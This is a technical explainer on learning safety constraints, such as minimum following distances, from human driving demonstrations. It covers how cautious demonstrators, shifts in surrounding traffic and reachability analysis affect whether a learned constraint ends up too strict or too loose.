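# Learning safety constraints from human demonstrations when people behave differently from the demonstrators

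## How does a machine learn a safety constraint from people, and what can change afterwards?

Inverse constraint learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers safety limits from recordings of people who kept to them. Engineers use it when a limit matters but nobody can write it down well, and the gap between two cars on a motorway is a typical example. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) note in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that drivers choose a minimum distance based on the traffic, the rules of the road, the weather and social norms. Hardly any drivers could give that distance in metres, and it changes with conditions. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe a motorway merge where cars can close up when traffic is slow and dense and the weather is good, but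 need more room when traffic is fast and sparse and the weather is bad.

Engineers can record many human drivers as they follow other cars, then use a program to work out from the recordings a minimum gap that an automated car must keep. The recorded drivers are the demonstrators. The people in the other cars, both in the recordings and later around the automated car, are the surrounding agents. The minimum gap is a constraint, meaning a limit on behaviour that must hold whatever the journey is for. The program learned it from particular demonstrators driving among particular surrounding agents, and the automated car may later drive among people who behave quite differently.

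### The decision problem behind the gap

Researchers treat a car following another as an agent that makes a sequence of decisions. The state is everything relevant at a given moment, including the gap between the two cars, their speeds and the positions of neighbouring cars. The action is what the following car does next, such as braking, accelerating or steering. A policy assigns each state an action, or a probability for each possible action. A transition model gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. On a motorway, this model includes the behaviour of the surrounding drivers, because the gap a second from now depends on the driver in front as much as on the follower.

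Two numbers then score what happens. The reward measures progress on the task, say metres covered. The cost measures danger, and a threshold fixes how much cost the car may run up. The result is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) set out for driving demonstrations, among other cases, in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. The agent looks for the policy π that will

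maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to Jⱼ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ cⱼ(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ξⱼ for every j.

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, r is the reward, cⱼ is the j-th cost and ξⱼ is its threshold. For example, one cost may be for the gap and another for speed. E is the average over possible random outcomes, and the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight.

Suppose the cost is 1 at every step with a gap under 20 metres and 0 otherwise. A threshold of zero makes this a hard constraint, so the car may never come closer than 20 metres. A positive threshold makes it soft. With γ at 0.99 and a threshold of 2, a car that spends the first ten steps of a drive too close accumulates a discounted cost of about 9.6. If it does so on one drive in five and otherwise keeps its distance, the average is 1.9 and the policy satisfies the constraint, even though the car sometimes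 drives too close. For collisions, most people would want a hard constraint. With either kind, progress cannot make up for exceeding the threshold, whereas enough progress can outweigh a reward penalty.

### The learning loop

In the forward problem, the program uses a known cost to find a policy. In inverse constraint learning, it uses traces of the demonstrators' policy to find the cost. Most methods also give the program the reward, because many combinations of reward and constraint would explain the same driving. Lindner and colleagues instead allow each demonstrator to have a different, unknown reward.

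The program searches for the constraint in rounds. In the first round, it solves the task with no constraint. A car rewarded for metres covered closes to within a metre or two of the car ahead, because closing the gap adds to the distance it covers. The program compares this with the recordings and finds that no demonstrator drove that close. The demonstrators would have gained by doing so but didn't, so the program forbids such distances. It then solves the task again under the new constraint. The car now follows at perhaps eight metres, where no demonstrator drove either, so the program expands the forbidden region. The rounds stop when the machine's driving matches the recordings.

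Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, give a compact statement of the two alternating steps. For a single task, and leaving out an average over past rounds, it reads:

policy step: π* = the policy with the highest J(π, r) among those with J(π, ĉ) ≤ δ

constraint step: ĉ = the cost function c with the highest J(π*, c) − J(π_E, c)

J(π, r) is the total reward that policy π collects on average, J(π, c) the total cost, π_E the demonstrators' policy and δ a small tolerance. The constraint step looks for the cost function that charges the machine's driving as much as possible and the demonstrators' driving as little as possible. In practice this is a classifier that learns to tell the two apart. (What the finished constraint stands for mathematically is less obvious than it seems, and depends on the system that produced the recordings.)

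The loop learns to forbid only actions that the reward encourages. No demonstrator reverses on a motorway, but a car rewarded for progress has no reason to reverse either, so reversing never appears in the comparison and the learned constraint may well not forbid it. This does no harm as long as the reward stays the same. If the car is later given a task in which reversing increases its reward, the constraint may allow it to reverse on a motorway.

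### Where the method came from

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) infers unknown constraints from safe demonstrations. Its method samples other ways of doing the demonstrated task that obey every known rule and score better. If the demonstrator was close to optimal, each of these better routes must break some unknown rule. The method then divides the space into cells and tries to label each one safe or unsafe, so that every cell on a demonstrated route is safe and every sampled route crosses at least one unsafe cell.

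Scobee and Sastry (2019) made the idea probabilistic in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assumed that people choose a route ξ with probability proportional to e^R(ξ), where R(ξ) is the route's total reward, so routes with higher reward are more likely to be chosen, but not certain. Forbidding some states rules out every route through them and makes the remaining routes more probable. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that rules out the routes with the highest total probability without ruling out any route that a demonstrator took.

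If anything can count as a constraint, a machine can trivially explain the demonstrations by forbidding everything the demonstrators did not do. Scobee and Sastry avoided this by adding very small constraints one at a time, starting with the one that explained the most, and stopping when another constraint barely improved the fit. Their method also needed demonstrations free of violations, so a single driver recorded at ten metres is enough to rule out a minimum distance of twenty metres.

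That version worked on a finite list of states and required a model of how actions change them. Gaps and speeds vary continuously, so in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Anwar, Malik and colleagues replaced the list with a neural network. The network takes a state and an action and returns a number between 0 and 1, with values close to 1 for whatever is allowed. Training alternates between improving the policy by reinforcement learning (trial and error for reward) and adjusting the network to separate the policy's driving from the demonstrators'. An extra term pulls the outputs towards 1, which discourages unnecessary prohibitions.

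Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, recast the loop as a game. A policy player seeks reward within the constraint, and a constraint player picks the constraint that penalises the policy player most relative to the demonstrators. The paper then sets several policy players, one for each task, against a single constraint player, so that the demonstrations cover more states. A learner that tries a little of everything will enter many harmless states that the demonstrators had no cause to visit, and on a single task the constraint player gains by forbidding them all. In the paper's example, a kitchen robot should not break plates, whether it is making toast or washing up. Similarly, commuters and lorry drivers on the motorway want different things from a journey, but both need to avoid hitting the car in front.

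Newer work keeps the basic inference but changes how demonstrations are grouped or collected. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) sort a mixed, unlabelled set of recordings into groups with different preferences while inferring one set of constraints for all of them. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025), the program chooses the start and goal of the next demonstration so that the demonstrator's route reduces the remaining uncertainty about the constraint.

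### Why the recordings contain almost no unsafe examples

All of these methods have to infer the boundary between safe and unsafe behavior from safe examples alone. This is partly by design, since demonstrators are meant to do the task properly. Collecting unsafe examples can also be unethical. To record violations of a following distance, someone would have to drive dangerously close to other people, deliberately and repeatedly.

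Letting the machine learn by trial and error is no better, because its trials may include the violations it is meant to avoid. Offline methods avoid this by learning from a fixed set of recordings. But Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, object that recent offline methods still rely on a second set of recordings, from policies that may break the constraint. Their method fits a model of the system's motion to the safe recordings alone. It then uses the model to compute nearby variants of the recorded motions that would have earned more reward, and treats these as violations without anyone having to perform them.

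The label "unsafe" is a conclusion about the demonstrators' motives. The machine labels a twelve-metre gap unsafe because the demonstrators could have gained by driving that close and did not, rather than because any car in the data crashed at that distance. But a driver who leaves sixty metres because she is in no hurry produces the same recording as one who believes that anything less is dangerous.

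### Three ways in which people can differ from the recordings

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a system learned from and the situations in which it is used. The two come from different probability distributions. For example, the car ahead might stop hard once in a thousand kilometres of recorded driving but once in fifty kilometres on another road. Imitation learning, in which a machine copies demonstrated behaviour, is highly sensitive to such shifts, and *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) treats them as a significant safety risk. When a machine learns a constraint from people, the mismatch can arise in three places.

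**Demonstrator shift** means that the people recorded differ from the people the rule later applies to, or from those who judge it. The recordings might come from driving instructors who keep a fifty-metre gap, while the automated car carries commuters who would keep twenty-five metres and find the car timid. Such differences are common. Shah and colleagues note that city drivers range from aggressive to cautious under the same speed limits and lane boundaries.

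**Surrounding-agent shift** means that the others in the scene behave differently in use from how they behaved in the demonstrations. For example, the recorded drivers followed cars that braked gently, but the automated car follows cars that brake late and hard, so a gap that used to be long enough is now too short. In the CMDP, the reward and the cost can stay the same while the transition model changes. Liu and colleagues make this link in their benchmark, describing the population of drivers as the source of the transition model and the recorded trajectories as samples from it. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) deliberately creates such a shift in a simulated motorway merge with changing traffic density and driving aggressiveness, and holds some conditions back from training.

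**Policy-induced shift** occurs when people change their behaviour in response to the machine. If an automated car reliably leaves forty metres in front of it, other drivers may learn that they can cut in, making the traffic around the car rougher. Recordings made before the car's arrival cannot contain that reaction, and a simulator that replays them cannot reproduce it. In the motorway task of Liu and colleagues, which consists of 3,041 scenarios taken from real traffic data, the neighbouring cars follow their recorded trajectories whatever the controlled car does. Writers on imitation learning, apparently including Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, use the same term for a different problem, in which the machine's small errors lead it into states that the demonstrators never visited, even if nobody else reacts.

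These three changes can happen together. A car that learned its gap in one country and drives in another may have unfamiliar passengers and traffic, and after some months other road users may have got used to it.

### Two ways of being wrong

A learned constraint is over-restrictive when it forbids safe behaviour and under-restrictive when it allows unsafe behaviour. If a car can safely follow another at twenty-five metres, a constraint requiring fifty is over-restrictive. The car will struggle to merge, and other cars will keep filling the space ahead of it. If traffic conditions require a gap of forty metres, a constraint that allows twenty is under-restrictive.

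Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, trace both errors to a common way of scoring whole journeys. The program estimates how likely each step is to be safe, which in practice means how much it resembles the demonstrations, and multiplies the estimates. A journey of a hundred steps, each rated 98 per cent safe, therefore scores only 0.13, and a policy that has to keep this score high will avoid almost anything unfamiliar. Yet the policy can still favour a journey with a few steps rated around one half if the reward is high enough, and those steps may be the dangerous ones.

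The over-restrictive error can also occur when the demonstrations leave out some safe behavior. In a small grid world that Shah and colleagues built, neither type of demonstrator had any reason to cross certain ordinary tiles, and the program marked some of them as forbidden.

Counting either error requires knowing the true limit, and nobody knows it for human drivers. Liu and colleagues therefore set a limit themselves, a distance of at least 20 metres, and trained artificial agents to respect it and serve as demonstrators. They marked journeys that broke the limit as infeasible. They then scored each method by how often its policy broke the true limit, which exposes under-restrictive constraints. They also measured the reward the policy collected before any violation, which falls when a constraint is needlessly strict. The test is well controlled, but it leaves out the human demonstrators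 whose habits are in question.

On a real road, an under-restrictive gap is easier to notice than an over-restrictive one, because it will eventually lead to a near miss or a collision. An over-restrictive gap can persist for years, because a car that always keeps fifty metres gathers no evidence about whether thirty would be safe. Knowing that the demonstrators were cautious does not settle which error to expect. A forty-metre gap learned from careful drivers in calm traffic may be longer than a brisk driver needs in that same traffic, but too short for anyone following cars that brake without warning.

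## Can cautious demonstrators show where the real limit lies?

Suppose the shortest safe gap on a stretch of motorway is 1.0 second, meaning that the following car passes any given point one second after the car ahead. Every recorded driver keeps at least 1.8 seconds. The recordings fit any minimum gap up to 1.8 seconds, because no driver broke it. That includes 1.5 seconds, which is needlessly strict, and 0.6, which is dangerous. Recording a thousand more drivers with the same habits would not rule out any of these limits.

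Statisticians call a quantity unidentifiable when different values of it would produce the same data. A program has to assume something about why the drivers stayed back to get a single limit from such recordings, and that assumption determines whether the limit is too strict or too loose.

### How caution turns into a constraint

Take a program that knows the reward and assumes that drivers choose as in Scobee and Sastry's model. Suppose that each extra second of gap lowers the reward by β, and that a constraint forbids gaps shorter than L. The probability density of a driver choosing gap g is then

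p(g | L) = β e^(−β(g − L)) if g ≥ L, and 0 otherwise.

This density rises with L until L reaches g, so the most likely limit is the shortest gap in the recordings, 1.8 seconds. Each driver who keeps a gap of at least 1.8 seconds multiplies the likelihood of a 1.8-second limit, relative to the true limit of 1.0, by e^(0.8β). With β = 2, the factor is about 5 for one driver and nearly nine million for ten, so adding more of these drivers increases confidence in the wrong limit.

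That constraint is too restrictive, but the same recordings can also produce the opposite error. Suppose the engineers believe that drivers value comfort, and write a reward that is highest at a gap of 1.8 seconds. The program attributes to a constraint only the part of the gap that the reward doesn't explain. This reward explains all of it, so the program infers no constraint. If the car later gets a more urgent task, nothing stops it from closing to 0.6 seconds.

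Zhang and colleagues prove a lemma that extends Chou and colleagues' argument about better routes to short stretches of a route, provided that the comparison includes the best permitted continuation. The proof is sound, but it assumes that the demonstrator is optimal. If a driver keeps a 1.8-second gap because she likes the extra space, the same reasoning classifies a 1.5-second gap as a violation.

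The researchers do not expect the lemma's conditions to hold exactly, so they measured how well the rule works in practice. In each round, their program takes 256 short stretches of recorded motion and makes 64 random variants of each. It simulates every variant for 24 steps and keeps those with a higher predicted reward than the original. On five simulated robot tasks with hidden constraints, at least 92 per cent of the variants it kept actually contained a violation.

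The final policies also broke the constraints 35 to 97 per cent less often than those of ICSDICE, the main earlier method that learns from fixed recordings. ICSDICE had the same 50,000 expert steps plus 200,000 steps from policies that might break the constraint. On three of the five tasks, the safer policies earned less reward.

These demonstrators were artificial agents trained for the same reward that the program received, so the lemma's assumption was nearly true. A smaller experiment hints at what happens when it is less true. The program had to recover a single number from one demonstration, the position that a robot must not go behind. The true value was −3.0. The estimate was −2.98 for a two-legged runner but −2.05 for a four-legged robot, which forbids almost a full unit of safe ground. The four-legged robot's demonstration also fitted the mathematical conditions for optimality less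 well, and the paper links the two. A cautious driver would cause the same over-restrictive error. This is only one case, though, and ICSDICE's estimate on the same task erred the other way, at −3.99.

Two further tests show how much the learned constraint depends on the reward. When trained only on the higher-reward variants, the constraint rejected every step in the test data on all five tasks. It needed a second training signal, which uses the conditions for optimality at the demonstrations themselves, to put the boundary in a useful place. In the other test, replacing the known reward with one learned by a neural network raised violations on one four-legged task from about 15 to 89 per thousand steps. Training the network to match the slope of the true reward as well as its value reduced violations only to 67.

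### What the recordings can guarantee

Lindner and colleagues' method, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), finds behaviour that must be safe if the demonstrators were safe, whatever their goals were and however well they pursued them.

Engineers first choose features, which are numbers that describe each step. One feature might be 1 whenever the car is speeding and 0 otherwise, and another might do the same for following too closely. A policy's feature expectations are the discounted totals of these numbers, averaged over possible journeys:

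f(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ f(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Multiplying by 1 − γ turns each total into a share of time, with earlier steps counting slightly more. The method assumes that every unknown cost is a weighted sum of the features, but the weights and thresholds can be unknown. The total cost Jⱼ(π) is then the same weighted sum of the feature expectations.

Now take two safe drivers and toss a coin before each journey to decide which of them to copy. The cost of this mixture is the average of their two costs. If both are below the threshold, so is the average. The same holds for any number of drivers and any odds, so the method treats all mixtures of the demonstrators as safe:

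S = { π : f(π) = Σᵢ λᵢ f(πᵢ), with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ λᵢ = 1 }

Here πᵢ is the i-th demonstrator's policy and λᵢ is its weight in the mixture. On a chart with one point per driver, S is the convex hull of the points, the shape a rubber band makes stretched around them. The paper's first theorem is that every policy in S satisfies the true constraints, whether the demonstrators are optimal, timid or clumsy. The program then turns the edges of the hull into costs and thresholds, and a standard solver can search the hull for the best policy for any new reward.

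A corollary shows that no larger set can have this guarantee. For any policy outside the hull, some set of constraints fits all the demonstrations but forbids that policy. The simplest example is constraints that run exactly along the hull's edges. Allowing more than the hull therefore requires an added assumption or new evidence.

The guarantee holds only if the features capture whatever makes driving dangerous and the demonstrators really were safe. The program must also estimate each driver's averages from a limited number of journeys, so the theorem for that case allows a small excess over the threshold and a small chance of a larger one. The paper also describes a stricter hull that leaves room for estimation error, but this hull can be empty when there are few journeys.

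### Three drivers and two limits

Suppose Ann spends 2 per cent of her time speeding and 5 per cent too close to the car ahead, which gives her the point (0.02, 0.05). Ben is at (0.10, 0.02) and Carla at (0.04, 0.12). The true limit for each feature, unknown to the program, is 0.2. All safe driving therefore lies in a square with sides of 0.2 and area 0.04.

The hull of the three drivers is a triangle with an area of

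½ × (0.08 × 0.07 + 0.03 × 0.02) = 0.0031,

which is about 8 per cent of the square. A policy at (0.06, 0.06) falls inside the triangle, so it is certainly safe. One at (0.15, 0.15) is also safe, but the program has no way of confirming it.

A driver at (0, 0), who never speeds and never follows too closely, is also outside the triangle. The method does not assume that less speeding is safer, because the weights in the cost could have either sign. If engineers make the mild assumption that less of either habit never makes driving more dangerous, they can add everything below and to the left of the triangle. The guaranteed region then grows substantially, to 22.5 per cent of the square, but it still leaves out more than three quarters of safe driving.

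In an appendix, Lindner and colleagues divide behaviour into known-safe, known-unsafe and undecided. Behaviour inside the hull is known-safe. To identify known-unsafe behaviour, they assume that each demonstrator was optimal for their own reward, and that each reward is a weighted sum of the features. They also rule out rewards under which all the demonstrators do equally well. A cone extends from each corner of the hull, away from the other demonstrators. If Carla's driving scores higher than Ann's and Ben's under her own reward, every point in her cone must score higher still. She would have driven that way if the constraint allowed it, so the cone must be forbidden. Everything outside the hull and the cones is undecided, and Lindner and colleagues suggest that a program could start there when choosing which demonstrations to request next.

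This reasoning fails badly for Ann, Ben and Carla, who were all well within the limits. Their three known-unsafe cones cover about 10 per cent of the square, and all of that area is actually safe. A policy at (0.03, 0.15) counts as known-unsafe because it lies beyond Carla. The faultless driver at (0, 0) also counts as known-unsafe, because he is in Ann's cone. Another 82 per cent of the square is undecided. The demonstrators' caution makes the hull small, but everything in it is still safe, while the known-unsafe label can be wrong.

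### When more demonstrators help

With enough demonstrators, the best reward available inside the hull can come close to the best reward that the true constraints allow. Lindner and colleagues call the difference policy regret, and they prove that its expected value falls to zero as the number of demonstrators grows, given either of two models of how people behave.

In one model, each demonstrator is exactly optimal for a reward that is a weighted sum of the features, and future tasks come from the same range of rewards. The best policy for such a reward always lies at a corner of the true safe region. A demonstrator who cares only about speed will push speeding to 0.2, and one who gains most from following closely will push that to 0.2. If demonstrators' rewards vary enough, the recordings will eventually include every corner that a future task could require.

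In the other model, demonstrators can make mistakes. They are Boltzmann-rational, meaning they choose each safe policy with probability proportional to e^(βG), where G is the policy's total reward. Better policies are more likely, but every safe policy has some chance of being chosen, including those right at the limit, though that chance can be tiny. With two features, γ = 0.9, β = 1 and four corners, the theorem's formula requires about two billion demonstrations for a 95 per cent chance of zero regret. The formula describes a worst case, and in the paper's driving simulation about 200 demonstrations were enough for high rewards.

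Uniformly cautious drivers fit neither model. They are not optimal, because they could earn more reward without exceeding the limit, and they are not Boltzmann-rational, because they never go near the limit even by chance. If nobody ever spends more than 12 per cent of the time too close, the hull never extends past 0.12. In a later task that rewards only close following, because it saves time, the car then earns 40 per cent less reward than the true limit of 0.2 would allow, however many drivers the engineers recorded.

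Finding the limit therefore requires demonstrators with a reason to approach it, such as people who are late for a flight. These are also the people most likely to have crossed it, and a single unsafe demonstrator removes the guarantee for the whole hull. Engineers who screen out risky-looking drivers protect the guarantee but may also remove the evidence of where the limit is.

### Choosing a level of confidence

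*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that lets the user choose a confidence level, such as 90 per cent. The method is designed to learn a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. If the constraint is a minimum following distance, the learned minimum should be no shorter than the true minimum in nine cases out of ten.

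The method starts from the fraction of people who would judge a given journey safe. This fraction is unknown, so the program describes it with a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a proportion. The distribution's two parameters act like counts of votes for "safe" and "unsafe". The program then uses a value below the distribution's average, set so that the true fraction exceeds it with the chosen probability.

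For example, suppose eight people all vote "safe". At 90 per cent confidence, the program can rely on a fraction of only 0.77. With eighty unanimous votes, the fraction rises to 0.97. In the real method, the votes are fractional and come from a neural network that compares the journey with each demonstration, so more demonstrations should give a looser constraint at the same level of confidence.

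This also tests whether there are enough demonstrations. The user sets a target reward, and the program finds the best policy under its current constraint. If that policy misses the target, the user collects more demonstrations and the program tries again.

The method was tested on five simulated robots with random disturbances and on Liu and colleagues' motorway task, with either its 20-metre minimum distance or a maximum speed of 40 metres per second. Each experiment was repeated 50 times. At 70 per cent confidence, the rate of violations during training fell below 30 per cent for every robot except a pendulum, which was difficult for all the methods. The paper treats this as agreement with the chosen confidence. However, that confidence is the chance that a constraint is strict enough, which need not match the share of journeys that break the true limit.

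The trade-offs were as expected. On a two-legged walking robot with 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence from 30 to 90 per cent reduced violations and reward. With confidence fixed at 80 per cent, going from 100 to 300 demonstrations raised the reward, and violations ended below 20 per cent in each case.

Cautious demonstrators are a problem for this method too, because the confidence level covers only the uncertainty from having few demonstrations, not the possibility that the demonstrators had other reasons for staying back. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a known reward and demonstrators who make no mistakes, and that it cannot guarantee zero violations. If every driver keeps a 1.8-second gap, the program could assign very high confidence to a 1.8-second limit. The test for enough data might then keep failing because the car cannot reach its target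 reward at that distance. That would be a useful warning, but the suggested remedy of collecting more demonstrations would work only if the new drivers were less cautious.

### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

All of these methods except the hull itself rely on a model that connects what people want with what they do. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how wrong such a model can be before the conclusions fail in the related problem of inferring a reward from behaviour. They call a model robust to an error if, despite the error, the reward inferred from unlimited data has the same best policies as the true reward.

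The assumption that people are exactly optimal is not robust to any error. The Boltzmann model is much more robust. It still gives the correct optimal policies if the real demonstrator takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often, however the other actions are distributed.

This condition distinguishes noise from caution. Suppose the best gap is 1.0 second. A driver who usually keeps 1.0 second but sometimes drifts back to 1.8 is noisy, but the inference still holds. A driver who usually keeps 1.8 seconds breaks the condition, however consistent she is, because her most frequent choice is not the best one. Averaging over many drivers removes the error caused by noise but not the error caused by caution.

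A stricter standard is that the inferred reward must rank all policies in the same order as the true reward. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, a plain-language account of their work, Skalse and Abate (2023) suggest this standard for complex settings where a program may be unable to find the best policy and has to compare imperfect ones. By this standard, the Boltzmann model can be wrong only about the value of β, the number that sets how noisy it assumes people are.

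These theorems are about rewards. A longer version of the work, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), leaves environments with constraints to future research. Applying the results to following distances is therefore an analogy, although a close one, since many constraint learners use the same models of behaviour. The theorems also count a reward as a failure even if it leads to almost the right policy, so small errors in the model may still do only small harm.

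Telling a driver who is held back by a limit from one who is in no hurry takes outside information, such as asking the driver or knowing how hard the cars can brake. Having the program learn how cautious people are from the same recordings is not enough. Skalse and Abate point to a 2018 analysis by Armstrong and Mindermann, which found that learning people's goals and habits together from a single stream of behaviour always allows degenerate solutions.

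Skalse and Abate's 2023 paper also shows that, whether or not the demonstrator is cautious, none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or transition model. A program that gets either wrong can draw false conclusions even from a demonstrator who behaves exactly as the behavioural model predicts. Researchers often choose the discount factor rather arbitrarily, and the accuracy of a transition model for motorway driving is limited by how well it predicts the surrounding drivers.

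## Why does a learned constraint depend on how the other agents behaved?

If a car is travelling at 25 metres per second, two metres behind another, and the car ahead brakes hard, the driver behind can no longer prevent a crash. Careful drivers avoid following that closely at that speed, just as they avoid collisions. A program that learns only from which situations they avoid cannot distinguish a collision from a position where one would happen if the car ahead braked hard.

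Qadri and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, inverse constraint learning recovers all the states from which failure is inevitable, not only those where it has already happened. When one car follows another, the failure set contains only the states where the gap is zero, but the learned set also includes those where a collision can no longer be avoided. Control engineers call this larger set the backward reachable tube. Its size depends on how quickly the car can respond and on what the surrounding traffic might do. A constraint learned in one kind of traffic therefore implicitly includes assumptions about that traffic.

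### Safety as a game against the worst case

Engineers compute the tube with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which treats safety as a game between two players. One player chooses the control a, such as braking or steering. The other chooses the disturbance d, which stands for everything that affects the outcome but that the controller cannot choose, such as gusts of wind. The state s changes according to

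ds/dt = f(s, a, d).

Each player has a limited range of moves, A for the control and D for the disturbance. Let ℓ(s) be the distance from state s to the failure set F, counted as negative inside it. The value of the game is

V(s) = min over δ, max over a, min over t, of ℓ(sₜ)

where δ is the disturbance's rule for choosing its moves. Reading from the right, ℓ(sₜ) at its lowest is the closest the system ever comes to failure. The controller tries to make that closest approach as distant as possible, and the disturbance tries to bring it to zero. The tube contains every state where the disturbance wins:

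BRT(F) = { s : V(s) ≤ 0 }.

The overview *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) distinguishes a reachable tube, which contains the states that lead to failure at any moment up to a given time, from a reachable set, which contains only the states that lead to failure at exactly that time. The tube matters for a car because the car must avoid crashing throughout that period.

The game also needs a rule about what information each player can use. In the usual version, which *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) sets out, the disturbance can depend on the controller's actions so far but not on its future actions. This gives the disturbance a small advantage and makes the resulting tube somewhat conservative.

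To find the tube, a program divides the state space into a grid and works backwards from failure. Starting with the failure states, it repeatedly adds each state from which the disturbance can force the system into the set found so far, whatever the controller does. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 200 values per variable, three variables require 8 million cells and five require 320 billion.

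Every state outside the tube is safe, because the controller can keep the system outside it forever. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "control invariant" for a region that the controller can keep the system inside forever. The paper notes that obeying a constraint now does not guarantee obeying it later, because some permitted states lead unavoidably to forbidden ones.

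### Why the learning loop finds the tube

The proof by Qadri and colleagues begins with a lemma that compares two problems:

(a) maximise J(π, r) subject to J(π, 1_F) ≤ 0

(b) maximise J(π, r) subject to J(π, 1_BRT(F)) ≤ 0

Here 1_F is a cost of 1 in every failure state and 0 elsewhere, and 1_BRT(F) is the same cost for states in the tube. Both are hard constraints. By the lemma, (a) and (b) have the same solutions. Any policy that enters the tube goes on to fail, so a policy that never fails never enters the tube. The failure set lies inside the tube, so a policy that avoids the tube also avoids failure. Both problems therefore allow the same policies.

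If both are optimal, a driver who cares only about collisions and a driver who has memorised the whole tube will therefore drive the same way, so no recording of their driving can be used to tell them apart.

The theorem then shows what one round of the learning loop does with such recordings. The expert maximises reward plus entropy,

J(π, r) + H(π),

while never entering the failure set. The entropy H(π) measures how varied the policy's actions are. Because variety counts, the expert tries everything the constraint allows at least occasionally, and so visits every state outside the tube. The learner maximises the same sum with no constraint at all, so it visits every state, including those in the tube. A perfect classifier that compares the two assigns each state the cost

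ĉ(s) = log( ρ_L(s) / ρ_E(s) ),

where ρ_L(s) and ρ_E(s) measure how often the learner and the expert visit s. Outside the tube, both are positive and the cost is finite. Inside it, the expert's frequency is zero and the cost is infinite. The states with infinite cost are exactly the tube.

The assumptions require the learner to solve each step exactly, which takes unlimited data, and the expert to cover every safe state. The cautious drivers of the previous section violate the second assumption because they never come closer than 1.8 seconds. The program would then add all the safe states they left unused to the tube. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) also describes this problem.

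The lemma also assumes a worst-case disturbance, because entering the tube guarantees failure only in that case. If the car ahead could brake hard but never does, someone can follow it at two metres all day without a collision. The recordings therefore reflect the disturbances that the demonstrators faced or chose to guard against, which may be much milder than the worst that is physically possible.

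### An agile car and a sluggish one

Qadri and colleagues tested the theorem on a Dubins car, a simplified vehicle described only by its position and heading. The car had to drive around a circular obstacle with a radius of 1 to reach a goal. A disturbance could push it at up to 0.6 units per second along each axis. The car moved forward at 0.6 by default. In the agile version, its controls could raise or lower that speed by up to 1.5 and turn the car at up to 1.5 radians per second. In the non-agile version, both limits were 0.7.

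An agile car facing the obstacle can reverse at 0.9, slightly faster than the strongest possible push of about 0.85, so it can always back away. The non-agile car can reverse at only 0.1 and needs more than two seconds to turn 90 degrees, so it has to start avoiding the obstacle much earlier, which makes its tube larger.

For each version, the researchers trained an artificial demonstrator with access to the obstacle's location. They collected about 150 demonstrations with different starts and goals, and gave them to Kim and colleagues' multi-task method, which had no information about the obstacle. Separately, they computed the true tubes on a grid of 200 × 200 × 200 cells.

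The learned constraints resembled the tubes. The forbidden region was close to the obstacle itself for the agile car and clearly larger for the non-agile car, although the obstacle was the same and both demonstrators aimed to avoid it. The match was imperfect, which the paper attributes to parts of the state space that the demonstrations hardly covered. More tasks would have helped, but each one takes a lot of computation because the method trains a complete policy for every task in every round.

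This also explains why the result went unnoticed. Earlier experiments mostly used agile systems, where the tube is almost the same as the failure set, so the method appeared to recover the failure set.

The evidence comes from one simulated vehicle with three state variables and demonstrators trained to fit the theory, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about human drivers. But the argument does not depend on anything specific to Dubins cars, and the direction of the effect is hard to doubt, because demonstrators will leave more room when their vehicle needs more room to avoid trouble.

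### From the car's own agility to other people's behaviour

Qadri and colleagues changed what the car itself could do and kept the disturbance the same. Applying their result to surrounding agents is therefore an inference, not a finding of the paper. The inference needs two further steps, both well supported.

One approach is to treat other people as the disturbance, which is standard practice in reachability analysis for driving. *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2020) defines the state as the position and motion of two cars relative to each other. The automated car's steering and braking are the control, and the human driver's are the disturbance. The analysis determines whether the automated car could avoid a crash even if the human driver tried to cause one.

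The other step follows from the formula for V. Suppose D grows because other drivers brake harder or swerve more. Every rule δ that was available before is still available, along with new ones. A minimum over more options can only be lower or the same, so V falls or stays put, and the tube grows or stays put:

if D_calm ⊆ D_rough, then BRT_calm(F) ⊆ BRT_rough(F).

More agility has the opposite effect, because a larger A gives the controller more options and can only shrink the tube.

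In *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2020) computed such tubes for two cars. They sorted driving at a T-junction and a roundabout into six modes, such as braking or turning left, each with its own range of acceleration and turning. They computed a tube for each mode and another for everything the other car could physically do. In the comparison they show, the tube for the full physical range was the largest.

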